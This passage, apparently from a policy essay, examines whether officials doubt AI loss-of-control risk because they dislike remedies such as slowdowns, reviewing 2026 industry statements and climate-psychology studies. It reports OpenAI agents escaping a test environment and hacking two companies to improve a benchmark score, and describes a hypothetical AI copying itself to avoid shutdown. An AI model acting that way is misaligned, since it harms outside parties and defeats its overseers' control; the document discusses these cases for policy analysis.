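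Whichever of them is right about timing, the lock-in argument concerns the remedy. Under the rule above, lock-in raises the cost of acting or reduces the share of the harm that a law would avert, but it doesn't change the probability of disaster. Accepting everything Ball says about path dependency gives an official no reason to think an AI system is less likely to escape control.

Ball mostly keeps his views on AI risk separate from his views on regulation. He thinks a model is unlikely to go rogue and set out to harm people, but his reasons have nothing to do with regulation. He argues that an AI that wanted power would do better to create wealth than to use force, because businesses have been the most successful conquerors of modern times. He also doubts that intelligence alone is enough to act quickly in the physical world.

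Ball could have found these arguments convincing partly because he dislikes regulation. Wiblin remarked that people's views on AI governance often depend more on how plausible they find loss of control than on anything else. Their views on governance could also affect how plausible they find it. But Ball takes other dangers seriously that might also call for regulation. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, and worries that AI will leave most people with little useful work and little power. Someone who denied problems to avoid regulation would have good reason to deny those too.

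He also says that he needs more confidence to recommend a policy than to hold an opinion. He would bet in financial markets on his view of the future, but being 60 or 70% confident of it isn't enough for him to support ambitious laws that affect many people. His record is consistent with this. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models, but in 2025 he supported its milder successor, SB 53. In between, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which persuaded him that AI was about to improve quickly. This new evidence and the bill's milder terms probably both contributed to his support.

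### An observation that would separate the two

If an official doubts the danger for a fair reason, it should make no difference whether she hears about the remedy before or after the evidence, because she ends up with the same information either way. But if she dislikes the remedy, hearing about it first may lead her to look for flaws in evidence she would otherwise have read with a more open mind.

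Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this idea to test for political bias. They showed 1,500 Americans real ballot proposals, a reason for or against each one, and the names of politicians from one party who supported it and politicians from the other who opposed it. The views of their own party's politicians strongly influenced people, but it did not matter whether they learned these views before or after reading the reason. People who treat their party's opinion as useful information would respond this way.

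In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari told people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. Like the people in the second group, a minister who has to defend her government's opposition to a slowdown knows her side before she reads a report on AI risk.

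To test for solution aversion in the same way, researchers would give officials an account of what AI systems have done in tests and a proposal for a moratorium, varying only which came first. They would then ask how likely a serious loss of control is if nobody intervenes. Lower estimates from those who read the proposal first would suggest solution aversion. The officials would have to be new to the subject, because anyone who already associates loss of control with a moratorium will think of one even when the proposal comes second. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out bias, since an official whose dislike of a slowdown shaped her opinion of AI years earlier would give the same answer either way.

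Outside an experiment, it would help to see whether officials are as suspicious of reassurance as they are of warnings. An adviser who would lose from a moratorium has a motive to say that the risk is small. Suppose an adviser with this motive would say so with a probability of 0.9 whether the risk is minor or serious, while an honest adviser would say so with a probability of 0.9 if it is minor and 0.1 if it is serious. An official who initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is serious, and a 60% chance that the adviser has this motive, should lower her estimate of the risk only to about 14% after hearing his reassurance. If she saw only a 10% chance that he had the motive, she should lower it to about 5%. An official who is deeply suspicious of campaigners for a moratorium but accepts an investor's reassurance without question may be showing solution aversion, unless she has some other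 reason to think that the investor knows more.

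## The case that loss-of-control warnings serve the industry

Some critics think the heads of the leading AI companies would gain from the remedy for loss of control, although these executives' warnings seem to go against their own interests. If the critics are right, an official who dismisses the warnings is not protecting those companies.

The critics make two arguments that are hard to reconcile. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that talk of extinction distracts governments from harms AI is already doing. David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's science and technology council, thinks such talk is a route to regulatory capture. A company that wants to distract governments would prefer that they pass no law, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture needs them to pass one.

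### Distraction from present harms

In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies saw this as a serious threat to their profits. That March, Elon Musk and some other executives joined a call for a moratorium on AI development, but none of them stopped their own work, so he suspects that the call had another purpose. In his view, it made present harms look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it.

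As evidence that the strategy worked, Kayser-Bril points to a change in what officials said. American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction that company heads had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules companies had designed in the United States, and some months after that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, rather than agreeing on the strategy in a secret meeting.

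The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT also appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it could have made a politician worry about more powerful systems without any lobbying. Kayser-Bril doesn't measure attention, for example by counting the hours parliaments spent on deepfakes before and after the warnings. The two concerns can coexist, since some of the British lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence had also spoken about deepfakes.

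He also treats the executives as a group with one plan. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since rejected the 2023 proposal, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The May 2023 statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that later campaigned against Anthropic.

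### What company leaders and staff asked for in 2026

By 2026 the requests were specific enough that one could ask who would pay for them. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

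A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, including Amodei and staff of Google, Meta and smaller laboratories. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the signers as asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The request would have cost the companies almost nothing at the time, because the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

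Amodei went further on September 12. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the pace, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the four biggest laboratories as endorsing a slower pace "even at a cost". Later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

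On November 30 Amodei outlined a law to regulate AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main proposals as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

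In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. An official who hears "slow down" from Amodei and "stop" from PauseAI is therefore hearing two remedies with very different costs to the industry.

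### Who would pay

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting (quoted in VandeHei and Allen).

Sacks's objection has some support, because a fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for a small company. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half its revenue. But Amodei proposes frontier legislation, and a law that covered only the developers of the most capable models would cost the start-up nothing. Sacks's objection is strongest if lawmakers extend the rules to businesses that adapt someone else's model. They may want to, since safety advocates also worry about small open-weight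 models.

The waiting period takes companies' time instead of their money. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival waits 75 days alone, its lead shrinks to about two weeks, but if both wait, it keeps the full three months. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to design a rule that companies will accept, but it also means the critics are partly right, since the leader slows down without losing its position.

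A small change in the rule could reverse this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with that trigger would delay whichever company was ahead and let a follower catch up without waiting, so a leader trying to capture the regulator would be unlikely to want it.

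The following table lists who would probably bear the cost of each remedy. These are inferences from how the remedies would work, and nobody has measured the costs.

| Group | Audits and evaluators | A wait of 60 to 90 days | A general pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | Small relative to revenue | Slower progress, but it keeps its lead if rivals wait too | Loses most of its expected growth |
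| Close follower | Small relative to revenue | Gains if only the leader must wait | Stuck in second place |
| Start-up adapting existing models | Heavy if the law covers it | Little direct cost | No better models to build on |
| Open-weight developer | Heavy if the law covers it | Little, unless it is at the frontier | Stuck behind, if its country takes part |
| Chip maker | Almost none | Perhaps some delayed orders | Loses many orders |

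Open-weight developers have a further reason to distrust Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter that supporters of open-weight models published in July 2026. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on such models, but he called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the mass use of a stronger model's answers to train a rival. A crackdown would protect the leading companies from cheap imitators, but Amodei justified it by the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States and of people using models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. One of the proposals that would most clearly help his company therefore relies on a warning about misuse. Officials who are suspicious of loss-of-control warnings because they serve the industry should be suspicious of misuse warnings for the same reason.

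Chip makers sell to both leading and trailing AI companies, so they gain nothing from a rule that favours one group over the other. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls, which reduce chip makers' sales in China however fast AI develops.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and a delay to the company's next model. The rise suggests that investors did not expect a serious loss. But it is weak evidence, because it was a single morning's movement in shares that had been trading for less than two weeks and had dropped below their initial price only days before. Shareholders may also have doubted that Congress would ever pass the longer wait.

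### Whether conduct matches the warnings

The day before those shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement objects that the company warns that self-improving AI could "escape human control, yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

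In its announcement, the center claimed that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The center also points out that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and says the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company in the lead can make others more cautious. A spokesperson quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", so that companies would compete on safety as well as products. The statement defended the company's strategy in general and did not answer the center's charges individually. In his November essay, Amodei acknowledged a tension, writing that a leading company has more influence over the others but that "being ahead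 also accelerates the field". He added that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

A company can race to develop AI and sincerely want everyone to slow down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would rather slow down together than race together. An executive in this position would keep racing and ask the government to stop everyone, and so would an executive who cared only about burdening smaller rivals. An official therefore can't infer much about an executive's motives from the fact that the company is racing.

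A company's voluntary sacrifices are more informative. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He called this "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, though protecting the weights also protects the company's most valuable property. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. If a new generation of models takes six months and all progress stopped during the wait, 14 days would reduce the pace by about 7%, and 75 days by about 29%. Both reductions would be smaller in practice because staff could keep working with older models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’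 on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

A company that races only because its rivals do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, should lobby for a strict law that binds them all. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress, and thought it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it already was. He also feared that it would block stronger laws later. A weak law passed early would suit a company that wanted both distraction and capture, because it would satisfy the demand for action while placing little burden on the company.

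Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said that some ideas, such as pacing, were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking for government power to block training and for a federal law that left states free to go further in most areas. The company may have meant this all along, or it may have changed its position in response to the criticism. The text it supports once Congress starts negotiating will be better evidence than the draft or the essay.

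### Political money and political costs

The AI industry's political spending has more than one aim. The super PACs that Trippenbach and colleagues describe want to elect legislators who will leave AI largely unregulated. Anthropic, which has long advocated compulsory risk assessments, told investors before its share sale that it too had backed political groups and expected to continue. Anthropic and these super PACs probably want different laws, so a single total for the industry's election spending would combine money spent on conflicting goals. Lobbying is even harder to interpret because a company can lobby for a bill and for weaker terms in it at the same time, which is roughly what the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of doing.

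The warnings also seem to have made enemies for the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the same document for investors, said its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company mentioned investigations, government contracts and visas for its staff. Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this doesn't prove that the warnings have harmed Anthropic. But *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington is losing patience with AI leaders and sees them as a political liability. If the warnings are meant to win over officials, they have not been working very well.

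Loss-of-control warnings don't seem to have put off investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its share sale still raised more than $81 billion. Karpf had pointed out in September that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to go public (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Investors may have taken the warnings as a sign of how powerful the product was, or ignored them as boilerplate.

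### Whether the industry is one interest

The signers of the November statement included the founder of PauseAI, the heads of ControlAI and CeSIA, a co-founder of the open-weight company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some of them think AI may kill everyone, and others want fewer obstacles to building it. They agree about Anthropic, so an official's distrust of the company is little evidence of what the official thinks of the danger. The companies are also divided internally. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models their companies have built, and that some want to stop training new ones.

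To predict disbelief from the cost of a remedy, one therefore has to specify the remedy and whom it would hurt. Officials close to start-ups and open-weight developers should be the most averse to audits. Officials close to the leading companies should mind audits less, but be as averse as the first group to a general pause. If both groups were equally sceptical about loss of control when someone proposed audits, the cost to industry would be a poor explanation of their scepticism.

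Officials can be averse to a remedy too. A defence official who wants to stay ahead of China may dread a slowdown even when Amodei requests it, and may find the danger less believable as a result. The charge of regulatory capture doesn't affect this version of the theory. If Sacks is right about the plan, Congress should write a different one, but AI systems would still be just as hard to control.

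The executives who acknowledge the danger are asking for a remedy they can accept. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his confidence that it can be done allows the company to continue. If solution aversion affects him, it would affect that belief. He could readily believe in a risk large enough to justify a 90-day wait and still find it hard to believe in one large enough to justify closing the company.

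## Whether the effect holds up in later studies and among officials

The theory that dislike of a slowdown biases officials or executives depends on an effect that Campbell and Kay found in four small American samples. Nobody appears to have repeated any of those studies with the same texts and questions on a larger sample. Brookfield's thesis on immigration comes closest, and its results were mixed. The lack of a replication leaves the size of the effect very uncertain, though it isn't evidence against the effect.

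Later writers have mostly taken the finding as given. In *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, a review of experiments meant to change people's views on climate, Rode and Ditto cite it as evidence that people are reacting to climate policy more than to climate change. The experiments they discuss alongside it mostly measured support for policies, which can rise without any change in whether people believe the planet is warming. Hardisty and colleagues, for example, found that people supported a charge on carbon more readily when it was called a "carbon offset" than when it was called a "carbon tax", and that the new name removed the gap between the parties.

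One large replication project concerns an effect other than solution aversion. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) proposed to repeat an experiment that Feinberg and Willer had published ten years earlier, this time with 6,860 people. The original experiment found that among people who strongly believe the world is just, a dire warning reduced scepticism if it presented the problem as solvable and increased it if it didn't. The messages differed in how much hope they offered, and a hopeful message can still propose a solution that the reader strongly dislikes.

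### Geoengineering and trust in climate science

The largest comparable experiment, *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015), tested 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Geoengineering means altering the environment on a large scale to offset warming, for instance by taking carbon dioxide out of the air or making clouds reflect more sunlight. Dan Kahan is the Yale professor who wanted researchers to study solution aversion outside the laboratory. He and his colleagues were not trying to replicate Campbell and Kay's 2014 paper, since they had circulated a draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, before it came out.

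Everyone in the experiment read what looked like a scientific article. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought, so the world would face climate risks for well over 1,000 years even if emissions stopped at once. Before reading it, each person read one of three news stories. In one, a group of scientists responded to the article by calling for stricter emission limits. In another, the same group called for investment in geoengineering. The control group's story was about a town that made property developers guarantee the cost of new traffic lights.

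Kahan and colleagues grouped people by their values instead of their party. People who favoured hierarchy and individual enterprise rated the article 0.17 standard deviations more credible after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. People who favoured equality and community rated it 0.20 standard deviations less credible after reading about geoengineering.

These effects are small. If half of a group would accept an article after reading about emission limits, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations would raise that to about 57%. The jump from 22% to 55% in Campbell and Kay's small experiment is a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, more than five times as large. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect such a gap if the small experiment had overestimated the effect.

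The control group provides a baseline that the 2014 climate experiment lacked. The gap between the two groups' ratings was about as wide after the geoengineering story as after the control story about traffic lights, but among Americans it was wider after the story about emission limits. The disliked remedy therefore seems to have divided people more than the attractive one united them, which favours aversion over attraction. The evidence is indirect, though, because the gap would also widen if liking the emission limits made egalitarians trust the article more.

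The remedies affected trust in the article more than belief in the danger. Reading about emission limits strengthened the link between hierarchical values and dismissing climate risks, but the overall gap between the two groups' views of those risks didn't differ significantly among the three stories. Most participants had formed their views on climate change years before, and one article was unlikely to change them. Similarly, an official with a settled opinion about AI might stop calling a report biased if it came with a milder remedy, but still think the danger is remote.

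Besides proposing different remedies, the stories also had different pictures. The one about emission limits had photos of smokestacks and of women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the other had drawings of futuristic machines. A reader who dislikes environmental campaigners could have reacted to the banner.

Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story didn't reflect mainstream scientific opinion. Kahan and colleagues described geoengineering in their abstract as a supplement to cutting emissions, but participants read that it was a more effective alternative to stricter limits. This objection doesn't affect the psychological finding, but it limits how the finding can be used. Officials might accept the danger of AI more easily if campaigners told them that monitoring alone will keep it under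 control, but current monitoring methods don't justify that promise.

A British experiment suggests that an attractive remedy raises trust in the science only among people who already have a disliked remedy in mind. Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, gave some members of a nationally representative sample a short introduction to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The introduction made no difference to most people's trust in climate science, but it raised trust among conservatives who had first been asked about paying taxes on polluting energy. Perhaps the question reminded them of the tax, and the technology looked like a way to avoid it. If so, a milder remedy would make loss of control of AI more believable to officials who associate that risk with a slowdown, but not to those who have never heard of one. However, the effect appeared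 in only one political group and with one order of questions, so it may be a fluke. Fairbrother claims only partial support for the idea that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike regulation.

An easy remedy could also make a danger seem smaller. Rode and Ditto describe an experiment in which an optimistic message about climate change gave people more hope but lowered their estimate of the risk. In Kahan's experiment, by contrast, people who read about geoengineering were slightly more worried about climate change than the control group. Supporters of a slowdown may similarly fear that officials who hear about monitoring will lose interest in anything stronger. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested for this kind of complacency in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024) by measuring 2,284 Americans' donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions and stated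 support for a carbon tax. Learning about geoengineering had no significant effect on support for cutting emissions, but the study did not measure belief in the danger.

### Republicans, sandbags and emission cuts

*Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,516 Republicans, compared with the 40 in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. The survey covers both mitigation (reducing climate change) and adaptation (preparing for its effects). Adaptation fits conservative ideas about self-reliance, and prominent Republican governors have funded it. If solution aversion is strong, Republicans should take climate change more seriously when the response is adaptation than when it is mitigation.

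Everyone answered questions about both adaptation and mitigation. The adaptation questions mentioned only extreme weather for half of the sample, and extreme weather caused by human-induced climate change for the other half. On a seven-point scale of belief, adaptation scored 0.38 points above mitigation, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, when the questions mentioned only weather. When they mentioned climate change, the difference was 0.11 points, or 0.07 standard deviations.

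The smaller figure is the better measure of solution aversion because it compares two remedies for the same problem. The larger one partly reflects that a Republican can believe storms are getting worse without believing that people caused them. Even the smaller figure is doubtful evidence about belief. Bayes and colleagues measured belief in the adaptation case by asking whether harm from extreme weather is getting worse, and in the mitigation case by asking whether climate change is happening and whether people cause it. Both scores also included answers about whether the issue is important and whether people should do more about it. Someone who thinks sandbags are sensible and carbon taxes are foolish would therefore score higher on adaptation, even if he thought the harm equally likely in both cases.

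Mentioning climate change lowered belief scores on adaptation from 4.51 to 4.14 among strong Republicans, but only from 4.80 to 4.77 among weaker ones. Strong partisans may care more about avoiding ideas associated with the other side. That would be a reaction to the problem's name, since the questions were about adaptation in both cases.

People's stated intentions followed a different pattern from their beliefs. The same Republicans said they were more likely to take steps against climate change, such as buying efficient light bulbs, than to buy sandbags or revise their home insurance. Bayes and colleagues suggest this is because light bulbs are more familiar and save money. A researcher who had measured only intentions would have concluded that Republicans prefer mitigation.

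### Remedies that divide people

Kay has continued to work on solution aversion, and two papers from 2025 report experiments that vary the remedy directly. In four experiments, Kafka and colleagues paired issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ with either a liberal or a conservative solution. The two sides then diverged, with people playing an issue down when its solution conflicted with their politics and playing it up when the solution suited them.

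This resembles the situation with AI more closely than any climate experiment, since Americans of both parties still hold fairly similar views about AI. It suggests that loss of control could become a partisan issue if one party adopted a slowdown as its policy. Kafka and colleagues found evidence that the process depends partly on zero-sum thinking, the belief that whatever one party gains the other must lose. But they measured how important or concerning people found an issue and how much attention they thought it deserved, which is closer to priority than to belief.

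*Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training* (Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay, 2025) compared compulsory with optional diversity training at work. Remembering or imagining compulsory training made people angrier at the loss of choice, and the angrier people were more likely to deny that social inequity is a problem, especially if they were conservative. Compulsory training on other subjects did not have this effect. But compulsory diversity training also signalled that the problem was important, which pushed people towards acknowledging it.

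Something similar could happen with a moratorium. A minister who hears that scientists want to halt a trillion-dollar industry may resent the idea, but may also infer that they must be very worried to ask for it. If the two reactions were equally strong, an experiment that compared only her final estimates would miss the solution aversion. Neither paper is an independent check on the 2014 findings, because Kay co-wrote all three.

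### Whether officials reason like survey participants

None of these experiments involved people with the power to adopt a remedy. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) came a little closer by combining surveys of the public with interviews with four former members of Congress.

In Van Boven and colleagues' 2014 survey, support for carbon pricing rose with belief in climate change, by 0.69 points among Republicans and 0.50 among Democrats for each extra point of belief on a seven-point scale. As they acknowledge, the correlation doesn't show which caused which. It is also partly built into the questions, because their measure of belief included agreement that cutting emissions would reduce climate change, which is a judgment about the remedy.

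The survey also tested the effect of party loyalty. When Democratic politicians proposed a carbon-pricing policy, 39% of Republicans opposed it, compared with 21% when Republican politicians proposed it. Opposition among Democrats fell from 16% to 7% when their own party proposed the policy. Van Boven and colleagues concluded from this and from the interviews that both citizens and policymakers tend to back what their own side proposes. An official may therefore reject an AI slowdown proposed by the other party but accept the same slowdown from a party colleague.

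Politicians may also deny a problem because they fear losing a primary, according to Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina. He lost his 2010 primary badly after saying publicly that he believed in climate change and favoured a carbon price. He told the researchers that "if politicians were at liberty to be themselves, they'd be far more reasonable." He said the voters who mattered were the 18% who turned out for the primary, and that his colleagues knew it. Those who denied climate change may privately have had no doubt about the science. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so legislators are probably freer to say what they think about it.

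There is better evidence that politicians misread facts that don't suit them. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. Each politician saw figures on how satisfied people were with two providers of a service, such as two schools, and judged which had done better. Some were told that one provider was public and the other private, while others saw the same figures with neutral labels. Politicians with strong views about privatization made more mistakes when the figures contradicted those views. The answers given under neutral labels show that the politicians could do the arithmetic. Distrust of the source is also a poor explanation, since the task was only to read the figures.

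Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to weaken the influence of politicians' attitudes, but it strengthened that influence. This is some evidence against the view that officials doubt the risk of losing control of AI mainly because nobody has briefed them. However, the Danish politicians had held views on privatization for most of their careers, and many officials have no such long-held views on AI. The politicians were also judging which provider did better, so the experiment doesn't show that disliking a remedy would lead them to deny a danger.

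The one large experiment on legislators and AI measured their interest. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email nearly all American state legislators, about 7,300 people. Some received a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Every email included an invitation to a webinar.

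Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information raised it about as much. The increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a story. Engagement meant clicking on the material or signing up for the webinar, and some of the clicks may have come from aides. In both parties, emails about ethical and social effects drew as much engagement as those about the economy and geopolitics. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI were more likely to respond, which fits the idea that many officials want to know more.

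These results don't show what legislators believed, since a legislator who clicks on a story about a danger may be worried, curious or looking for something to rebut. An email about a wrongful arrest also has little to do with loss of control. For research on solution aversion, the experiment is mainly useful because it shows that researchers can randomly assign what thousands of elected officials read about AI. A later experiment could vary the remedy.

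### The experiment that would decide the matter

To test whether the remedy explains why people find misuse more believable than loss of control, researchers would have to vary the remedy for both threats, not just for loss of control. Each participant would read about one of the two threats, followed by a targeted control, a slowing measure or no remedy, which makes six groups.

A published experiment has most of this structure. In *Controversy matters*, participants read an opinion piece by a fictional Dr. Wilson about influenza, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only gave information, and in others he also called for a law to warn the public or a law to regulate the problem. The researchers asked participants about Dr. Wilson because they wanted to know how credible people found a scientist who takes a position on policy. An experiment on AI would need to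 ask participants what they think of the danger.

The two warnings should differ only in the threat. The same panel of scientists, none of whom works for an AI company, would describe either an AI system that had helped a novice plan a biological attack or one that had copied itself to outside servers to avoid shutdown. The accounts would match in length, kind of laboratory evidence and number of possible deaths. In both cases, the same separate committee of legislators would propose the remedy, so that distrust of campaigners doesn't affect the comparison.

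The remedies should also be the same for both threats. The targeted control could be a required test for that threat, with companies free to keep training models. The slowing measure could be a two-year halt to training more capable models. If researchers instead paired misuse with DNA screening and loss of control with monitoring, people might respond differently because one remedy sounds more likely to work.

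Belief, priority and policy support need separate questions. Lauderdale and Blumenau, in *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, point out that voters who disagree about what to fix first may disagree about how bad a problem is for those it affects, how common it is, or whether government can do anything about it. The belief question should therefore come first and ask for a number, such as the chance that this threat will kill at least 10,000 people within ten years if governments take no further action. The condition about government action, like the one in the survey at the Harvard talk, keeps hopes about the remedy out of the estimate. Researchers could then ask participants to rank the threat against problems such as crime and unemployment, and finally whether they support the proposal.

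Some weeks earlier, the researchers would ask the same people how they feel about slowing AI development and how likely they think each threat is. They would then know who dislikes a slowdown, instead of guessing from party membership as in the 2014 climate experiment.

The four views then lead to different predictions:

| View | Belief in the threat | Priority | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
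| Officials dislike the remedy | Lower with the halt, mainly among people who already disliked slowing AI | Lower with the halt | Lower for the halt |
| Officials lack information | Higher than in the earlier survey, by a similar amount whatever the remedy | Rises with belief | Rises with belief |
| The remedy is a fair reason for doubt | The same with either remedy, if people trust the panel equally | May be lower with the halt | Lower for the halt, because it costs more |
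| The warnings serve the industry | Depends on trust in the panel, and may be lower with the required test, which large companies can easily afford | Follows belief | Lower for the required test among people who distrust large AI companies |

The warning always comes from the same panel, so the experiment can test only part of the view that the warnings serve the industry. A full test would also need groups that hear the warning from the head of an AI company.

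The groups that read about no remedy show which remedy people assume when none is mentioned. Suppose 60% of them think misuse is a serious danger and 45% think loss of control is, a gap of 15 points. When both threats come with the required test, the figures are 62% and 57%, a gap of 5. Then about 10 of the 15 points probably came from the slowdown that people had in mind when they read about loss of control. If the gap stayed at 15, something else would have to explain it, such as better evidence for misuse. Under solution aversion, adding the halt should lower belief in misuse a good deal and belief in loss of control only slightly, because people who read about loss of control had already thought of a slowdown.

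Statisticians call such a change in a gap an interaction, and it takes many people to detect one. When about half of a group believes in the danger, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and each 0.25 from the uncertainty in one group's percentage. An interaction compares four percentages instead of two, so detecting a 10-point interaction requires about 780 people in each group, or about 4,680 across six groups.

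If the true effect is about 7 points, as Kahan's result would suggest, an experiment needs around 800 people per group for a simple comparison and around 1,600 per group to test an interaction. With six groups, the simple comparison would require nearly two-thirds of all American state legislators, and the interaction would require more legislators than there are.

The full experiment is therefore realistic only with members of the public. After running it, researchers could give officials the most informative part, the warning about loss of control paired with either the required test or the halt. Two groups of 390 officials would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, and asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no would make the comparison more sensitive. The officials' answers would have to be confidential, since a legislator who expects hers to become public has the same reason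 for caution as Inglis's colleagues.

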